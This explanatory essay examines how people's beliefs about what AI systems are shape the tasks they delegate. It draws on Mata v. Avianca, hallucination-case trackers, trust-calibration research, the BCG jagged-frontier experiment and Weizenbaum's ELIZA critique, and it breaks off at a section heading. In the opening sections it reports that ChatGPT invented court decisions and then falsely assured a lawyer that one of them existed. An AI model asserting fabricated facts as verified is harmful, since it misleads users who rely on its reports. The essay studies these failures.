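# How beliefs about what an AI system is for shape the tasks people hand it

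## What it means to hand a task to an AI system

People decide which tasks to give an AI system based on what they think it is. Someone who thinks of it as a search engine will ask it for sources, while someone who thinks of it as an experienced colleague may ask it whom to hire. When people are wrong about what it is, they give it work it does badly or keep work it would do well. In an early, well-documented example, the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief in 2023 that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant.

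Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. The airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, who did Mata's legal work, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and relatives, and assumed it was a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and got general statements with no case law. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and each request produced what looked like real decisions, with names, citations and summaries. He quoted from them in a brief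 without having the full text of any of them, and a colleague who had read the brief for style signed it.

The belief also shaped how Schwartz interpreted signs of trouble. He looked up one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Because he thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, which would return only cases that existed, he assumed these were hard to find. He recalled thinking that they might have been unpublished or appealed. When he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it said that the case was real and that the major legal databases carried it.

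Castel did not accept all of this, and called "highly dubious" the claim that Schwartz still could not imagine fabrication after the other side and the court had both failed to find the cases. The mistaken belief therefore explains the original request much better than it explains why the lawyers stood by the results for weeks. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty for bad faith, based on the lawyers' conscious avoidance and misleading statements, but he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

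### Fabricated citations since 2023

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucination Cases* that in 2023 he had expected the publicity to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. It did not. Damien Charlotin's public database, also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

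The number of new cases has started to fall, though. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, with more than five weeks left. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think the total is high, all things considered. Since lawyers' use of AI has been rising, errors per use have probably fallen faster than the number of new cases. The database isn't enough to settle this, because it omits fakes that no court noticed.

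Most people caught submitting false AI-generated citations to courts are not lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers, but people representing themselves account for the majority of cases. In a smaller British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classed 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected entries as involving people representing themselves. False citations also appear in scientific papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 pointed to works that do not exist.

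The technology behind Schwartz's mistake has changed. Many assistants now search the web, and users can connect several of them to real court records, as Hicks recommends. Retrieval helps but does not eliminate false output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false output at rates of 17% to 33%, though those were older systems. In October 2026, the High Court in London found that a senior prosecutor had relied on a nonexistent case in deciding to continue prosecuting a child. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*) but held that the error did not affect the outcome. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian understands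 that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. The belief that a chat assistant is a search engine was false in 2023 but is now partly true, which may make it harder to correct.

### Delegation, judgement and calibration

A *mental model* is a person's idea of what a thing is, how it works and what it can do. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a guide for product designers, points out that people carry these models over from one thing to another, so someone who can steer a bicycle knows something about steering a motorcycle. Schwartz did this with what he knew about search engines. Mental models can also be too vague to help, and *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) found that most users' models were too abstract to explain individual searches.

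*Delegation* means letting a system's output stand as the answer, the decision or the finished work. *Consultation* means getting suggestions from the system and then deciding for oneself. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It classes asking for itinerary ideas and then editing them as consultation, and accepting a suggested line of code unchanged as delegation. People can misdescribe which of the two they are doing. Schwartz stated in his affidavit that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, which would be consultation, but under questioning he conceded that ChatGPT's output had been his research.

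Tasks differ in whether there is an agreed procedure for checking the result. Adding up a household budget has one, and two people who follow it will get the same total. There is no such procedure for deciding which item in the budget *deserves* to be cut. One member of the household may look for the least used item, another for the one whose loss would hurt least, and a third for the one that only a single person enjoys. A *judgement task* is one that requires someone to interpret a contested term, weigh values, or assess a person or a piece of work, and that has no agreed procedure for checking the answer.

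Much real work needs both checking and judgement. Hicks sorts the errors in AI-written legal work by what catches them, moving from checking towards judgement. A free lookup tool exposes a case that does not exist. Somebody has to read a real case to find that it does not support the point. Noticing that an argument subtly concedes too much takes a lawyer who knows both the client and the dispute.

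The standard terms for bad handovers predate chat assistants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in general, defined *misuse* as overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a system or biases their decisions. They defined *disuse* as neglect or underuse and named false alarms as a common cause, since operators who hear too many stop using the alarm. Neither term implies ill intent. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, *abuse*, for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance,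 which they thought could promote both misuse and disuse.

With generative models, which produce text or other content, misuse has also come to include handing over a task that others think people should do themselves, however well the system does it. This question doesn't arise with the *Royal Majesty*, because nobody thinks a human has to hold a ship's course for its own sake.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose an assistant corrects grammar properly 95% of the time and supplies an accurate citation 65% of the time. A user who expects it to be right 80% of the time on every task will be correct on average over an equal mix of the two, but off by 15 percentage points on each. This one belief leads the user both to recheck grammar that needs little checking, which is disuse, and to accept citations that need a lot, which is misuse. Biswas and colleagues found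 that people do carry their beliefs about a system's accuracy from one task to the next. A model can also be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, for example.

### How developers build a chat assistant

A chat assistant starts as a *large language model*, a network of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, developers feed it a vast body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.61 when *p* is 0.01. The procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average penalty. The weights end up holding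 a compressed, imperfect record of how text tends to continue.

In the second stage, developers train the model on sample instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's preferences between answers. This makes the model respond to requests in ways that human raters judge helpful, harmless or honest. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

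The third stage turns the model into a product. Developers add standing instructions, an interface, safety filters and tools such as web search. When the model outputs a search query, the surrounding software runs it and adds the results to the text that the model processes next. None of this changes the weights. Anything the product appears to remember is in the weights, the current conversation, or a store outside the model, such as saved notes or a user profile.

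In early 2023, ChatGPT generally worked from its weights and the conversation alone. A few weeks before Schwartz's brief, the computer scientist Jonathan May (2023), in *ChatGPT is great at what it's designed to do*, described complaints from people who took such models for "super Googles". He had asked for books about President William Henry Harrison and got a list in which most entries did not exist or had the wrong author. The invented decisions in Castel's order fit that account. *Varghese* bore the names of real judges and a correctly formatted citation, but the citation belonged to another case. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cited itself as precedent. Legal citations have a very regular form, so a model can easily produce a plausible one, but its weights may not hold which number belongs to which case. ChatGPT produced its assurance that *Varghese* existed in the same way, without looking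 the case up.

### Why "autocomplete" and "a mind like ours" both mislead

Lin also counts thinking of ChatGPT as autocomplete as a misconception, so by Lin's account Schwartz should not have adopted that view instead. It is one of six misconceptions that each stretch a true observation too far.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches next-token prediction | Further training and tools change what the product can do |
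| Models give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits common patterns | Bland output usually reflects settings and product choices |
| Models just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | The product may store information and feed it back in |
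| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | Fine-tuning alters the model itself |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence at a task and agency are different things |

The table relies on four distinctions: between how developers trained a model and how the finished product behaves, between everything the model could produce and the one sample a user sees, among the three kinds of memory, and between competence and agency.

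People who think of an AI system as autocomplete overlook the difference between how a model is trained and what the finished product can do. GeneGPT, a system that gave an existing model access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In another case Lin cites, a system that searched and synthesised scientific papers reached 85.2% precision on literature questions, against 73.8% for PhD-level experts with full internet access and up to a week per question set. Someone who thinks "it only predicts the next word" would not have handed over either task, which is disuse. That description of the mechanism is accurate, but it is a poor guide to which tasks the whole system can do.

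People who picture the system as a human-like mind make a different mistake, which is to take its fluency as evidence of other things that accompany fluency in people. A junior lawyer who can recite a decision's facts, judges and reasoning has almost certainly read it, and asking them "are you sure this is real?" makes sense because they can remember whether they looked. Neither inference held for ChatGPT in 2023. Lin therefore wants people to ask which concrete tasks the particular product they are using performs reliably, rather than whether the system has a mind.

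That is better advice, though Lin supports it with conceptual arguments and selected cases and does not measure how often each misconception leads someone to hand over the wrong task. The advice also works best where someone can score the answers. A tester can measure how reliably an assistant adds up a budget, but would have to decide what "deserves" means before scoring its choice of what to cut.

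Four views differ on how people should delegate tasks to AI systems. One is that people should decide task by task, based on measured performance, regardless of what they think the system is. Another is that people should keep certain judgements for themselves, even if a model scores well on them. A third is that the responsibility lies with the makers, whose products and claims shape what users assume. The last is that people delegate too little, and lose more by keeping work back than by handing it over.

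## The view that people should delegate by measured performance

The simplest of the four views is that a task should go to whoever does it better, person or machine, and that people hand over the wrong tasks because they misjudge how well the machine does them. On this view, Schwartz went wrong mainly because he expected ChatGPT's citations to be real. If he had known how often it invented them, he would have had reason to look up every one, even if he still called it a search engine.

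Delegating by measured performance guards against both overestimating a system, which leads people to misuse it, and underestimating it, which leads them to leave it idle. The standard also keeps up with the technology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that leading systems have passed documented expert baselines on a broad range of bounded, well-specified tasks, while people keep a measurable advantage in areas such as long-horizon reliability and genuine novelty. A list of suitable tasks drawn up in 2023 would be badly out of date by now, but the rule of giving each task to whoever does it better would still work, as long as someone had kept measuring.

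### Trust that matches capability

Lee and See developed a version of this view in 2004 for automation such as autopilots and factory controllers. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator can trust a controller without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on. Still, people tend to rely on what they trust, so their trust needs to match what the system can do if they are to avoid both misuse and disuse.

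Besides calibration, this match depends on what Lee and See call *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if their trust barely changes when a system goes from failing half the time to failing a tenth of the time. Specificity is about whether people trust a whole system or one function of it, and whether they adjust their trust from moment to moment or only over the long run. The user who expected the same accuracy on grammar as on citations had no functional specificity.

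Lee and See review some encouraging evidence that people can match their trust to performance. When one automatic controller in a plant developed a fault, operators lost trust in it but kept their trust in similar, independent ones. Users of a chat assistant have no such boundaries to guide them, because they enter every task in the same text box. People also have to judge themselves correctly, and in another study participants had more confidence in their own ability than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

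Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They say designers should show a system's past performance and how it varies with the situation, and train operators in what reliability to expect. They also suggested that simpler, less capable automation might sometimes serve people better than a more capable system they cannot understand.

### Consultants at the jagged frontier

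A 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group showed that this matching can be hard even for skilled people doing familiar work (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first version September 2023). The paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, takes its title from the boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. The boundary is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on either side of it.

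Each consultant first did a comparable task without AI as a baseline. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One group of 385 consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 produced useful output for this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored these consultants' answers 32% higher on average.

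The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. Of those working without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. Together, the two AI groups were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the group without AI, and they spent less time on the problem. The introduction seems to have reduced accuracy, although the difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level.

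The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4's answer, and most of them would have found the right one alone. Based on measured performance in each task, the best policy was to use GPT-4 for the shoe task and ignore it for the brand task, but the consultants had no obvious way to tell which task it would help with.

The experiment cannot show how often this happens, because the loss comes from a single task that the researchers designed to be hard for GPT-4. The figures are also specific to a model from early 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

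### Accuracy on the questions people choose to ask

The experimenters chose the consultants' tasks, but ordinary users decide what to ask. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) explains how this affects what a model's accuracy means.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of question *x* in that set, and let *t*(*x*, *f*) be 1 if model *f* answers *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. The model's benchmark accuracy is then

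Σ *p*(*x*) · *t*(*x*, *f*).

In everyday use, people pick the questions according to what they think the model can do. Let *h*(*x* | *f*) be the share of question *x* among the questions that people give to model *f*. The accuracy they experience is

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*).

A better model gives more correct answers, which raises *t*. But it may also lead people to ask different questions, including ones it gets wrong.

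Suppose one model correctly answers every question that another does, and some that the other doesn't. It can never score lower on a fixed set of questions. But Vafa and colleagues prove that it can score lower on questions people choose, as long as it makes at least one mistake and the weaker model gets at least one question right. If people ask the better model only a question it fails, and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the better model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. How often the ranking flips depends on how people choose their questions.

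Vafa and colleagues assume that people choose where to use a model by generalizing from what they have seen it do. They define the *human generalization function*, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), as the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered question *x*′. Someone who watches a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary maths but conclude nothing about how well it knows Japanese literature. A model is aligned with this function if people can tell from a few interactions where it will succeed.

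### A worked example: arithmetic and calculus

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models, and the numbers here are added to their example. A 100-question maths test has 50 questions on arithmetic, 25 on single-variable calculus and 25 on multivariable calculus. The weaker model can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is odd by human standards because students learn single-variable calculus first. The weaker model scores 50% and the stronger one 75%.

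Suppose a user tries both models. The user correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, gives it the 50 arithmetic questions and gets 50 right answers. After seeing the stronger model handle multivariable calculus, the user assumes that it can do all of maths and gives it all 100 questions, of which it gets 75 right. The weaker model is therefore more accurate on the questions it is given, at 100% compared with 75%.

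The stronger model also supplied 25 more right answers, so which model is the better choice depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Let a right answer be worth 1, a question kept back 0, and a wrong answer −α. The weaker model is then worth 50 and the stronger one 75 − 25α. The two are equal when α is 1, and the weaker model is the better one to deploy when α is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

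| Cost of each wrong answer (α) | Weaker model, used for arithmetic | Stronger model, used for all maths | Stronger model, used only where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 75 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| 5 | 50 | −50 | 75 |

When the penalty for a mistake, α, is above 3, the user would do better with no model than with the stronger one used for everything. The last column shows the result that proponents of the accuracy view hope for. With the same model, a user who knows about the gap scores 75 whatever the penalty, so the mistaken belief lowers the user's score by 25α.

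The same reasoning shows how confident a person should be before handing over a question. If the chance of a right answer is *b*, handing the question over is worth *b* − α(1 − *b*), which is positive when *b* is greater than α/(1 + α). The threshold is 50% when α is 1, 90% when it is 9 and 99% when it is 99. Caution alone would not have helped the user in the example, who was sure that the stronger model could do single-variable calculus and so would have met any threshold.

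### What people inferred from a model's answers

To find out how people generalize from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

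Participants were more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one. Some gave reasons that showed their mental models of the AI. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know," as if the AI were a calculator. Another supposed that it had a database of questions already answered.

Such inferences often failed. Llama-2 70B, an open model released by Meta, correctly worked out which position one footballer ended up in after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that the model would correctly answer an almost identical question about another player, but it got that one wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises related work by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which people judged how hard a task would be for a language model by how hard it would be for a human.

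Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well such beliefs matched their actual answers. A question adds *b* to the score if the model gets it right and α(1 − *b*) if the model gets it wrong, so confidence earns credit in the first case and doubt in the second. They divided the total by the highest possible total, which puts every score between 0 and 1. Four of the eight models show the pattern:

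| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at a threshold of 50% and worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them for too much. This looks like the possibility that Lee and See raised twenty years earlier.

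### How much the reversal proves

The reversal is small. At 99%, the best and worst models differ by only 0.013, on a sample of 500 question pairs with no margins of error given. On a second measure, which Vafa and colleagues report in an appendix, GPT-4 still led at 95% and came last only at 99%. The comparison also uses BERT's estimates of what people would think, rather than answers from people who had used these eight models. BERT was reasonably good at this. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that had not, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time.

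The scoring method matters more than any of this. At 99%, a wrong answer carries 99 times the weight of a right one, so nearly the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong. Dividing by the highest possible total then removes the effect of how many it got wrong. The score therefore roughly measures how much people doubted the model on the questions it failed, and a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means they gave it a little over a 60% chance of answering them correctly.

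Suppose one model fails 20 questions in 100, and people's average confidence in those wrong answers was 62%. Another model fails 60, and their average confidence in its wrong answers was 61%. The second model scores slightly better because people were less confident in its wrong answers. Yet if people handed over questions in proportion to their confidence, they would get about 12 wrong answers from the first model and 37 from the second. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline. People seem to have been no better at foreseeing GPT-4's failures than those of much weaker models, but that doesn't show they would have been better off with Alpaca.

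*Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), an MIT news article about the research, gives prominence to the claim that people predict other people much better than they predict language models. That claim is based on a small check with two kinds of question and 300 answers from 15 people. In the same article, Rambachan suggests that people may get better at predicting language models as they gain experience with them.

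No one seems to have published a rerun of the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an earlier study with a similar result, in which people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. The closest newer experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), had more mixed results. In it, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

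People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could well be chance. The gap should have been larger if people expect machines to find the same things hard that people do. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unhumanlike pattern of errors if they can learn it, much as they rely on calculators that cannot hold a conversation.

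The bids fell as errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But going from one error in ten to five in ten should make a 50-cent reward worth about 20 cents less, and the bids fell by only 6. The comparison is rough, since success also depended on the participants' own prompts. Still, it looks like what Lee and See call poor resolution, because the participants noticed that the tool had become less reliable but lowered their bids far too little.

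### How detailed the measurements have to be

Users whose impressions are this unreliable could be given test results instead, but results for a whole subject may be too coarse to show which tasks to delegate. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave language models 316 tasks from 31 datasets in fields such as medicine and finance. Each task was to predict one column of a table from the others. Within many datasets, GPT-4o-mini did worse than guessing on some columns and almost perfectly on others. The dataset a task came from explained only 19% of the variation in the model's scores.

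This is partly because some columns are harder to predict than others, whatever the method. When Ren and colleagues compared the model with a conventional one trained on the same data, the dataset explained 53% of the variation. So a model can be better in one field than in another. But a hospital that has tested a model on one prediction still knows little about how well it will make another, even from the same records. The pattern of the model's predictions was a better guide than its rating of its own skill, and users can examine that pattern without knowing the right answers.

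The economic model in Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows why average scores can mislead even when they are correct. Gans compares an AI system to a bridge whose spans sag in the middle. The pylons are known points, and the system has to interpolate between them. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who needs spans under 6 metres would be wrong to rely on the average of 5.

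In the full version, the known points lie at random along a line with density λ, so the average gap is 1/λ. The expected squared error in a gap is one sixth of its length. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap it falls in has an average length of 2/λ. The user's expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the error for a gap of average length. Doubling λ, which is how Gans represents a larger model, halves both errors, so the first is still twice the second.

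Someone who cannot see the gaps should use such a system only if they can tolerate an error of 1/(3λ). A person who knows where the gaps are should use it wherever the local error is small enough, and so gains even from a system they would otherwise have to refuse. Gans chose these assumptions to make the mathematics tractable, and real tasks do not lie along a line. Still, the model suggests that as systems improve, knowing their weak spots will matter less for low-stakes work, because a system eventually becomes good enough to use without that knowledge. The knowledge stays valuable for longer in high-stakes work, where people tolerate little error.

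### Tasks without an agreed measure

Delegating by measured performance assumes that somebody can tell which answers are right. Vafa and colleagues used only questions with a single answer that a computer could check. A judgement task has no such answer, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to do it "better".

In the brand case from the consultants' experiment, separate graders who did not know the right answer scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Consultants with GPT-4 scored 18% to 25% higher than those without it, and they scored higher even when their recommendation was wrong. If the case had had no right answer, these scores would have been the only measure, and GPT-4 would have looked like a clear improvement.

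Defenders of the accuracy view can reply that examiners and editors have always assessed work without an answer key, and that blind grading can do the same for work done by machines. The shoe tasks had no single right answer, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues had specialists in shoe design grade them again without knowing who had used AI. The specialists found even larger gains than the original graders had. But when specialists rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were 12% to 14%, so the size of the benefit seems to depend on what graders are looking for.

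Another part of the reply is that performance is only one of the three grounds for trust that Lee and See identify. The others are *process* (whether the way a system works suits the task) and *purpose* (whether its designers built it for that use). People can examine both when they cannot score the output.

The reply is convincing once people agree on what counts as good work. If a household decides to cut whatever it uses least, anyone can check whether an assistant picked the right item. But if the members disagree about that standard, measuring performance cannot settle the matter, because an assistant could score perfectly by one standard and badly by another. Supporters of the accuracy view can say that the household should choose a standard first and delegate afterwards, but the view gives them no way to decide whether the household may delegate that choice too.

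## The view that judgement should stay with people

Some critics think people should make certain judgements themselves, however well a machine performs. On this view, a household that asks an assistant which item *deserves* to be cut from the budget has given away a decision about what matters to it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the classic version of this argument in the 1970s, after seeing how people reacted to a chatbot he had written.

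### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words back into questions. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, describes how the program scanned each sentence for keywords and ranked some above others. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because people who talk about everybody usually have someone in mind. It could trigger the question "Who in particular are you thinking of". Another rule, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, turned "I am" plus any words into "How long have you been" plus the same words, whatever they meant. When no rule applied, ELIZA printed a stock phrase such as "please go on".

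Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could continue her conversation with ELIZA in private, and some users were hard to convince that it wasn't human. The Open University's *A very brief history of AI* quotes a proposal for computer therapy in hospitals short of therapists, where one system could handle "several hundreds of patients an hour". Weizenbaum wrote that people reacted this way because most had no idea how computers worked, so they could only explain what a computer did by analogy with their own thinking.

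*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the central passage of Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. He objected that computers would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought "judgment" was the wrong word for a result that logic alone produces, like a calculation with only one possible answer. Today's assistants can give different answers to the same question, because the software samples each token from a range of probabilities. Weizenbaum would hardly have counted this random variation as judgement, since he remarked in the same passage that computers could also flip coins.

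He gave two reasons for keeping such tasks from computers. The first was that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, a reason that would no longer hold if somebody found out. The second was that there were tasks computers ought not to do even if they could.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, challenged this in a review of the book. He thought that using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a person. He also pointed out that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too. He feared that patients who talked to a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this would do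 too much harm to human culture.

A count of cured patients would not measure that harm. But researchers could study whether machine therapy changes how patients see themselves, and Weizenbaum supported his prediction mainly with an analogy to surgeons who come to see everyone as a body to cut and sew.

### Fluent text in place of evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a related argument about large language models. They use the word *epistemia* for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluating whether a claim is justified, and the user feels that they know something without having judged it.

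Quattrociocchi and colleagues start from next-token prediction, which treats a true continuation no differently from an equally likely false one. Search engines return documents for the user to compare, but a chat assistant returns a single finished answer. People also tend to take fluency and confidence as signs of reliability, which often works with other people. As a result, nobody weighs the evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this is harmful even when the answer is right, and that it gets worse as models become more persuasive.

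In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi compares a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. Such a doctor might sound right and often be right, but most patients would feel differently about the diagnosis once they knew the doctor's background.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors list seven differences between how people and models reach a judgement. They mainly describe a model on its own, but many people now use products that can also search, run code and check their own work. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how far each difference still applies to such products.

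| Difference | The claimed contrast | With search, code and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from perception and social contact, models from text | Narrows for anything in documents, databases or files, but not for what nobody has recorded |
| Parsing | People take in a situation, models cut text into tokens | Remains, though code can get round some of the errors |
| Experience | People draw on remembered events and learned concepts, models on statistical associations | Saved notes add a record of past sessions, but not a lived past |
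| Motivation | People have feelings and goals, models have no aims of their own | Remains |
| Causality | People reason about causes, models rely on correlations | Narrows where the system can change something and observe the result |
| Metacognition | People notice doubt and can hold back, models must always answer | Too strong, though the ability is unreliable |
| Value | People's judgements express commitments and have stakes for them, models only predict text | Remains |

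Quattrociocchi writes in Scientific American that a model cannot "check its output against the world". That is true of a model working alone. But when an assistant writes a program, runs tests on it and corrects it after getting an error message, something outside the model's weights has shown that the first version was wrong. This check covers only what the tests cover, and no comparable test exists for whether a film suits a particular child.

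The claim about metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, is also too strong. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that models do not yet have robust metacognition but show tendencies that training and prompting can improve. Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a phrase like "I'm not sure" is only more text. But if a model produces the phrase more often when its answers are wrong, the phrase is still useful to users. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves call for tests of when systems express uncertainty or refuse to answer, and these tests would be of little use if no system could do either appropriately.

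They regard search and other tools as "partial mitigations" that may make things worse, because users find an answer more persuasive when it comes with sources. Since this claim is about users, it can hold even for an assistant that checks its work well. The British prosecutor's nonexistent case, which reportedly came from an AI response during an internet search, is the sort of error we would expect if they are right.

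Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept that the danger is real but think the comparison is unfair because it sets a person with colleagues, institutions and a lifetime of experience against a model without its tools, its users or the organisations around it. People on their own also mistake correlations for causes and express too much confidence. Human knowledge is often reliable because people catch errors through written records, replication and hostile review. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, the airline's lawyers and the court exposed the invented cases after Schwartz's own judgement had failed.

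Cabitza and Colombo add that a telescope does not see as a person does, yet astronomers can rely on it because they have procedures for checking and interpreting what it shows. They would therefore ask which operation people have handed to a model, and who still interprets, checks and answers for the result. These questions seem a better guide to delegation than the list of seven differences, most of which would also apply to a telescope.

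### When a model settles what a word means

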